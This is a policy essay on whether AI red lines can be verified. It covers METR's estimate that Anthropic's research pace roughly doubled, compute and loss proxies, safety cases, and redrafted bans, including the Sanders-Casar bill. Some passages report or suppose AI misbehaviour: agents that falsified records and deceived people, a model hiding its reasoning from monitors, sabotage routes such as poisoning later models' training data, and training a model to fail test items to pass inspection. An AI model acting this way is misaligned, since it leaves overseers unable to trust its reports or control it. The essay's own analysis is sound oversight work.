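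METR tested almost exactly this question in an assessment of Anthropic published on 5 November. The work lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

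The data included test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

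| Analysis | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's recent progress. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

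The result applies to well-specified tasks, which usually have clear answers. Salvaggio objects that companies train their models on this kind of task, so scores can rise quickly without an equal improvement in work that is harder to check. This is a fair limit on the finding, but headlines tended to omit it. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says only that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

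METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, although factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. Taken literally, 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have brought the pace to about 1.7 times the baseline. Whether that counts as a doubling "substantially attributable" to automation is a matter of interpretation.

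Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause, so readers can't check the 80% figure. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

### Had Anthropic crossed the line?

Anthropic's own statements changed a good deal between August and November.

| Date | Statement | Position on the threshold |
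|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI speeds up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | The private version of that report | "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| 2 November | Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing | The company "may imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | "plausible" that the July models had already crossed it |
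| 9 November | Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic's amended filing | The company has met it |

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the private and public versions of the August report. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was therefore literally consistent with the central estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. Anthropic did warn in the public report, though, that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, as SiliconANGLE noted.

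METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But the two organisations disagreed about the threshold, even though METR had seen the private report and a lot of other internal data.

METR's measurement could not have settled the matter, because its interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 and the line is at 2. If we treat the interval as a rough guide to probability, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is between 40% and 55%. As with the biology trial, the verdict would depend on who bears the burden of proof. Proving a violation would require the whole interval to be above 2, and proving compliance would require it to be below 2. Anthropic would therefore be cleared if an inspector had to prove a violation, but would fail if it had to prove compliance.

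More data would not easily resolve this. An estimate of 1.9 would clear the company only if the upper limit were less than 0.1 above the estimate, and it is now 0.9 above. Random error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so METR would need about 9² = 81 times as much data. Anthropic doesn't train nearly enough models for that. A larger sample also wouldn't settle which analysis to use, and that choice alone moved the estimate from 1.1 to 2.9.

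Anthropic ended the argument on 10 November by saying it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not because of what it had observed from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that this is compatible with the previous day's report on Mythos 5.2, which concerned a single model.

Including expectations in the threshold gives earlier warning, which is useful when a dangerous process may speed up. It also makes the rule harder to enforce. An inspector can read a company's internal forecasts and check whether its public statements match them, but can't show that a forecast is wrong until later. A real ban would also give companies a reason not to write such forecasts down.

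Anthropic's admission had relatively minor consequences for the company. Meeting the threshold requires stronger security, more logging and an externally reviewed report, but Anthropic can continue its research. If crossing the line had meant stopping, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to argue that 1.9 was below 2.

### Checking the speed against the work

An inspector can check the definitions by speed and by share of work against each other. Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, calculates how much faster its researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress.

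Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve by more than double the usual rate to double the total. Cotra estimates two to three times the usual rate, allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration AI caused. Finding better methods in turn requires both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

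rate of new methods = √labour × √experiment compute

If computing power for experiments stays the same, labour has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up, so a speed-up of two to three times takes about four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and each new one takes more work. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which is close, though such reports have all the weaknesses of surveys.

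An inspector could compare Cotra's estimate with records of how researchers spend their time. If AI does some tasks ten times faster, the bottleneck formula gives a fourfold overall gain only when those tasks made up about 83% of the original work, and a ninefold gain only when they made up nearly 99%. If the records showed that AI had left half of the work untouched, a fourfold gain would be impossible, and either METR's estimate of AI's role or Cotra's model would be wrong.

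Cotra's assumption about labour and computing power is the weakest step. A smaller gain in labour would be enough if researchers could easily replace experiments with careful thought, but no amount of extra labour would help if experiments were a strict bottleneck. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck, which is some evidence against the strict case.

### What can outsiders infer from published data?

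Outsiders can track the performance of released models, but companies keep their best models to themselves for a while, or permanently. In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release an internal model it called "Model 2", which appeared stronger than any it was selling, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of internal models make that much harder to believe.

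Public tests are also becoming less useful as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure" even in public models.

Companies can help by publishing more direct measurements. On 22 November, OpenAI released a record of its pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it does on text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code:

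loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A lower loss means that the model predicts better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 60% would have a loss of 0.51.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's record that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as training grows, predict a slowdown, so the acceleration means that something important changed. For example, if every tenfold increase in compute removes 10% of the avoidable loss, an avoidable loss of 1.00 falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.73, and each drop is smaller than the last.

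The curve by itself doesn't show what changed. OpenAI might have used much more compute, found better data or invented better methods, and either people or AI might have made the discoveries. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, but that forecast doesn't establish what caused the change. To identify the cause, an inspector would need to know how much compute went into each model and who or what came up with the main improvements.

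The choice of measure matters here too. OpenAI's progress on pretraining loss is far above double its earlier rate, while Anthropic's progress on its own benchmark index is about double. Either result might change if the companies swapped measures, so a threshold that applies to both would need a single measure.

Revenue is easier for outsiders to see but is a much weaker clue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026 up to the time of the article. But OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic about ten times. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the combined growth rate would rise even if neither company grew any faster.

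### A faster pace or a loop?

In a self-improvement loop, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. A doubling of research speed doesn't necessarily mean that a loop has begun, because AI might double the pace once without raising it further, as a better microscope might.

Two researchers at METR (2026) have introduced a set of simple economic models of this process. In the basic case, development accelerates only if each generation of AI models speeds up research by a larger factor than the difficulty of producing the next generation grows. Suppose a new generation takes six months to develop, and each generation makes research 1.5 times faster. If each generation is also 1.2 times harder to produce than the last, the development time is multiplied by 1.2/1.5 = 0.8 every round, falling from 6 months to 4.8 and then 3.8. If each generation is 1.6 times harder, the same research speedup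 is not enough, and the development time grows from 6 months to 6.4 and then 6.8.

An inspector therefore needs to know how quickly research is getting harder as well as how much AI helps. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which points towards a loop. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes, so outsiders can't judge how strong that evidence is. In its spring review, METR had suggested that Anthropic report how efficient its training methods become over time and how much it spends on each input to research. With both sets of figures, an outsider could at least estimate whether the same amount of work was producing more progress or less.

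## Can a line that cannot be checked be rewritten as one that can?

If an inspector can't tell whether a company has crossed a red line, lawmakers can change what counts as crossing it. They can regulate a proxy, such as the size of a training run or a model's score on a listed test. They can make the developer prove that its model is safe. Or they can impose duties, such as keeping logs and getting approval, and punish anyone who neglects them. Any of these can make violations easier to prove, but the new rule will miss some dangerous models or stop some harmless ones.

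### Why proxies wear out

Training compute is the most common proxy. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that it is appealing because regulators can count it, detect it and deny it to people, and because only a few companies make the chips. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. An American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10^26.

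A threshold stays fixed while developers learn to do more with the same computing. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. The table applies those rates to a model that first took 10^26 operations and assumes that each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years | Chips needed for 100 days |
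|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 11,600 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1,300 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4 |

At the slower rate, regulators could keep up by cutting the threshold to a third of its value each year, though each cut would bring more developers and more harmless models under the rule. At the faster rate, a dangerous model would soon need so few chips that nobody could monitor every set of chips that size.

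Compute thresholds also exclude computing done after training. Ansari lists four ways to stay under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute for each answer. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or makes many attempts.

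*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes counting both kinds of compute:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

If *a* and *b* are equal, a model with a hundredth of another model's training and a hundred times its inference gets the same score. Scoring models this way closes the loophole in principle, but users can decide how long a model works on a problem, often well after the inspection, so the regulator would have to cap that time or assume users will choose the longest time possible.

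In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes that AI companies use pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss falls whether a company uses more chips or better methods, so it also reflects gains in efficiency. For this reason, a METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers loss "directionally much better than just compute".

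However, loss also has a large gap. Kaplan (2026), writing on behalf of Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A limit on loss would have treated them the same. It would also give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

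A test score is closer to the actual danger, but it loses meaning once developers train towards it, and under a ban they would want low scores. Suppose a rule forbids models that can answer at least 60 of 100 listed virology questions. A developer whose model answers 70 could train it to fail 15 of those, and it would pass the inspection with nearly all its knowledge intact. Keeping the questions secret would prevent this, but then a company couldn't be sure before the inspection whether its model was legal, which would be hard to defend if the penalty were prison.

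### Making the developer prove safety

The IDAIS scientists want developers to "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed". A developer would normally do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

In 2025, Anthropic published something close to a safety case, arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. It made three main claims: Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Anthropic also examined nine routes to sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of later models.

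METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how an outsider can examine such an argument.

1. METR read the full and redacted versions, along with a review by one of Anthropic's own teams.
2. It sent Anthropic a checklist to confirm the assumptions on which the argument most depended.
3. It asked follow-up questions in writing and in interviews, including how Anthropic had checked its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report.
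4. It judged the reasoning and evidence behind each claim, and graded its own objections as minor, significant or critical. A critical objection was one likely to change the conclusion.

METR's earlier draft contained 17 minor and 6 significant objections. The final version had 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them. METR mainly objected that Opus 4 could be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal. It still accepted the conclusion because of its experience with earlier models and because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

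METR also asked Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning any evidence that would change the conclusion if it proved wrong. An inspector enforcing a red line should insist on this, because otherwise the developer can dismiss any bad finding by saying that its case never depended on that evidence.

An argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous soon stops holding as models improve. Anthropic's case for Opus 4's safety relied heavily on the model's trouble with long tasks, but UK AISI has since tested models that almost always finish hacking tasks that would take a person 12 hours. Developers of such models have to rely more on claims about the models' goals and the quality of their own monitoring, which are harder to verify.

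In early 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but found several supporting claims weak. It said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. If a red line required approval before release, reviewers would not have that evidence.

A developer that can't make its case can't go ahead, and if none can make it, the rule pauses the whole industry. The standard of proof therefore matters a great deal. The IDAIS scientists mention "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs" as ways to make the case. Many models might pass if good test results were enough, but probably none would if the law required a mathematical proof that a model can't help with weapons.

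Suppose 4 of 100 models are dangerous. If the inspector has to prove danger and can do so for half of the dangerous models, 2 get through and no harmless ones are stopped. Now suppose the developer has to prove safety, and reviewers accept the case for 80% of harmless models and 10% of dangerous ones. On average, only 0.4 dangerous models get through, but about 19 harmless ones are stopped. Stopping that many harmless models to catch more dangerous ones may be a good trade if the danger is a pandemic and a poor one if it is fraud.

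### Punishing a missed duty

When a red line is written as a duty, an inspector can often prove a violation without measuring the danger. For example, Reason (2025) reported that a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of advanced AI to submit information about their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment. A prosecutor would need to show only that a company deployed a model without approval, whereas proving that the model tends to deceive people could take thousands of tests.

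Some laws already penalise conduct without requiring proof of harm or of intent. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* notes that European regulators can fine a company for poor data security even if nobody has broken in, and that supplying restricted software without a licence violates American export law whatever the supplier intended. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of thinking.) The essay also warns that companies may treat fines as a cost of doing business.

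A company can fulfil every duty and still build something dangerous. Duties are most useful when they produce evidence that the inspector would otherwise lack, and the following redrafts are meant to do that.

### A biological line

The IDAIS line on weapons says that no system may "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". To verify it directly, an inspector would need to measure uplift, which is slow and expensive. A redraft for biology could use a test score as a proxy:

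> Nobody may release a model that outscores the median virologist on the regulator's secret troubleshooting questions after testers have removed the model's refusals.

The inspector needs the weights, or a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and could then finish the test in days. But this rule would catch far too many harmless models. By early 2025 a model could already beat most virologists on such questions, yet in the laboratory trial that summer, novices with AI completed the main tasks no more often than novices without it. A higher pass mark would catch fewer harmless models, but nobody knows what score corresponds to real help with a weapon.

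The rule would also miss some dangerous systems. A specialised program might be able to design harmful proteins but unable to answer any exam questions. An agent might do only moderately well on the questions but be very good at running laboratory robots.

A better redraft would use the score only to decide which models need closer study, and keep the original prohibition for the final decision. The inspector would still face the difficult uplift question, but for fewer models. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly combines lists of chemicals with a prohibition based on purpose. Ansari likewise concludes that compute thresholds are useful for initial screening but not as a complete system of regulation.

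### A deception line

The IDAIS line on deception forbids any system "able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other lines. A redraft could combine a safety case with duties:

> Before using a model, even internally, the developer must satisfy the inspector that the model does not systematically mislead its overseers. The developer must keep complete records of training and internal use. If it learns that a model has falsified a record or misled staff about a test, it must report this within 72 hours.

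The inspector reviews the safety case, samples the records and compares them with the developer's reports. If a serious incident appears in the company's internal messages but not in its reports, that is a violation, whether or not the model's behaviour was systematic. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, once OpenAI found the entries its agents had falsified, it would have had to report them, even though they were only small trials.

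This version would miss a model whose deception nobody notices. It could also reward companies for poor monitoring, because they would have less to report. To counter that, the law could protect companies from punishment for incidents they report promptly and let inspectors plant examples to check that the monitors work.

The duty would also cover harmless mistakes, such as an agent misreading a log. If people use a model ten million times a day and it misleads someone about a test once in every 1,000 uses, reporting every case would produce 10,000 reports a day. The law would therefore need to define which incidents are serious enough to report.

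### A self-improvement line

The IDAIS line on self-improvement forbids any system "able to copy or improve itself" unless a person has explicitly approved and helped. It also covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". A redraft could turn the approval into a duty with named steps:

> No AI agent may start a training run above 10^24 operations, or change the code, data or scoring program for one, until a named employee has approved that step in writing. The company must keep the approvals for five years, notify the inspector before each run and admit inspectors who arrive unannounced.

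An inspector would trace a sample of changes back to their approvals. If 2% of changes lacked approval, checking 150 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The rule would catch an agent that fixed a harmless typo in the training code overnight. It would miss a company that split its work into runs just below the limit, unless the inspector added up related runs.

More seriously, the redraft would allow AI to do nearly all the research as long as somebody signed for each step. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that by August 2026, AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. That share could rise much further without violating the redrafted line.

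A speed limit would address this more directly. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed one for recursive self-improvement as part of a deal with China, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. But an inspector would need a measure of speed, and pretraining loss could be misleading. For example, Cotra and Denain (2026) reported in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss began falling much faster in early 2026.

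That might be a sign of a self-improvement loop. But *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and benefited from two years of human research all at once. If so, a speed limit based on loss would have penalised a company for catching up. Such a limit would also miss a loop that worked mainly through reinforcement learning.

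### The "precursor" traits in the Sanders-Casar bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which tries to define dangerous AI before it exists. The bill gives two definitions of superintelligence. One covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The other covers systems capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity". No inspector could safely test whether a system meets the second definition, and proof from real events would come too late.

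The bill therefore also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe the five in the table.

| Trait | Do current models have it? |
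|---|---|
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Yes, according to the sponsors |
| Can get around restrictions to hack into computers | Yes, according to the sponsors |
| Can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Possibly; Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons |
| Can deceive humans | Yes, agents have already done so |
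| Can modify its own functions | Depends on whether "functions" includes an agent's instructions and memory |

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies develop today. The bill's sponsors had said in a press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled, which may or may not count as "greatly" accelerating research, but the ban also applies to systems that merely "automate" it. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the traits, with criminal penalties for reckless as well as deliberate violations.

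The traits are also all capabilities. A model that never lied would still break the rule on deception if it could deceive someone when asked, just as an honest model could break the IDAIS line. One successful test is therefore enough to prove a violation, but the rules don't distinguish dangerous systems from merely capable ones.

The sponsors' stated aim in writing a broad ban is to stop companies from building "machines humans cannot control" (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Sanders argues that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar objects to companies setting limits according to their own tolerance for risk, which he says "is not how this works in any other industry".

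The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, so it may be partly intended to cover current systems. But Casar also says the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs. The permanent ban needs narrower definitions to leave room for that.

Critics of the Sanders-Casar bill disagree about what should replace it. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, opposes banning advances in AI because those advances could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist, thinks the bill "goes too far" but supports an AI agency and perhaps a temporary pause, in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He had called for such an agency in Senate testimony in 2023.

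The duties in the bill are much easier to enforce than the list of traits. Roll Call reports that the new department's rules would require companies to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. An inspector could use documents and dates to show that a company had broken either requirement. To make the traits equally clear, the drafters would have to replace words like "greatly" with a number, a baseline and a method of measurement.

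### Is an imperfect rule better than none that works?

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* argues that a ban on "whatever could cause human extinction" is useless in law because a court could apply it only after the harm. Nuclear agreements instead use specific quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The essay calls for similarly precise thresholds for capabilities such as autonomous replication and systematic deception.

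But the same essay shows why precise rules can fail. Companies would ask their lawyers to find the gaps, as they already do with tax law, and society can't tolerate a ban that is "80% avoided". The author particularly dislikes compute limits, which policymakers might choose because they are easy to measure. Capability thresholds would be more closely tied to the danger but harder for an inspector to verify.

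The American assault weapons ban of 1994 named particular guns and features, so an inspector could often identify a banned rifle by looking at it. But manufacturers removed some of the features and kept selling very similar rifles.

A broad prohibition is harder to evade by changing a detail, and employees can recognise a violation that its drafters did not foresee. But the Soviet Union violated the broad terms of the Biological Weapons Convention for most of two decades, and no inspector could stop it.

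The choice depends on how much of the danger a proxy covers and how quickly developers find ways around it. Roughly, a checkable rule catches more violations than an uncheckable one if:

share of dangerous cases covered × chance of detecting those > chance of detecting a case under the broad rule

Suppose a compute limit covers 40% of dangerous models and inspectors detect 90% of those. Inspectors would then catch 36% of dangerous models, compared with 10% under a broad rule that they can rarely enforce. If developers switch to methods that need less training, so that the limit covers only 10% of dangerous models, inspectors would catch 9%, slightly fewer than under the broad rule.

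Lawmakers can keep the broad prohibition for clear cases and also use proxies to decide where inspectors should look. The proxies would need frequent revision, which is easier for an agency than for a legislature. But an agency that can tighten a threshold can usually loosen it too, and a new government can abolish the threshold altogether. The American reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, for example, lasted less than 15 months.
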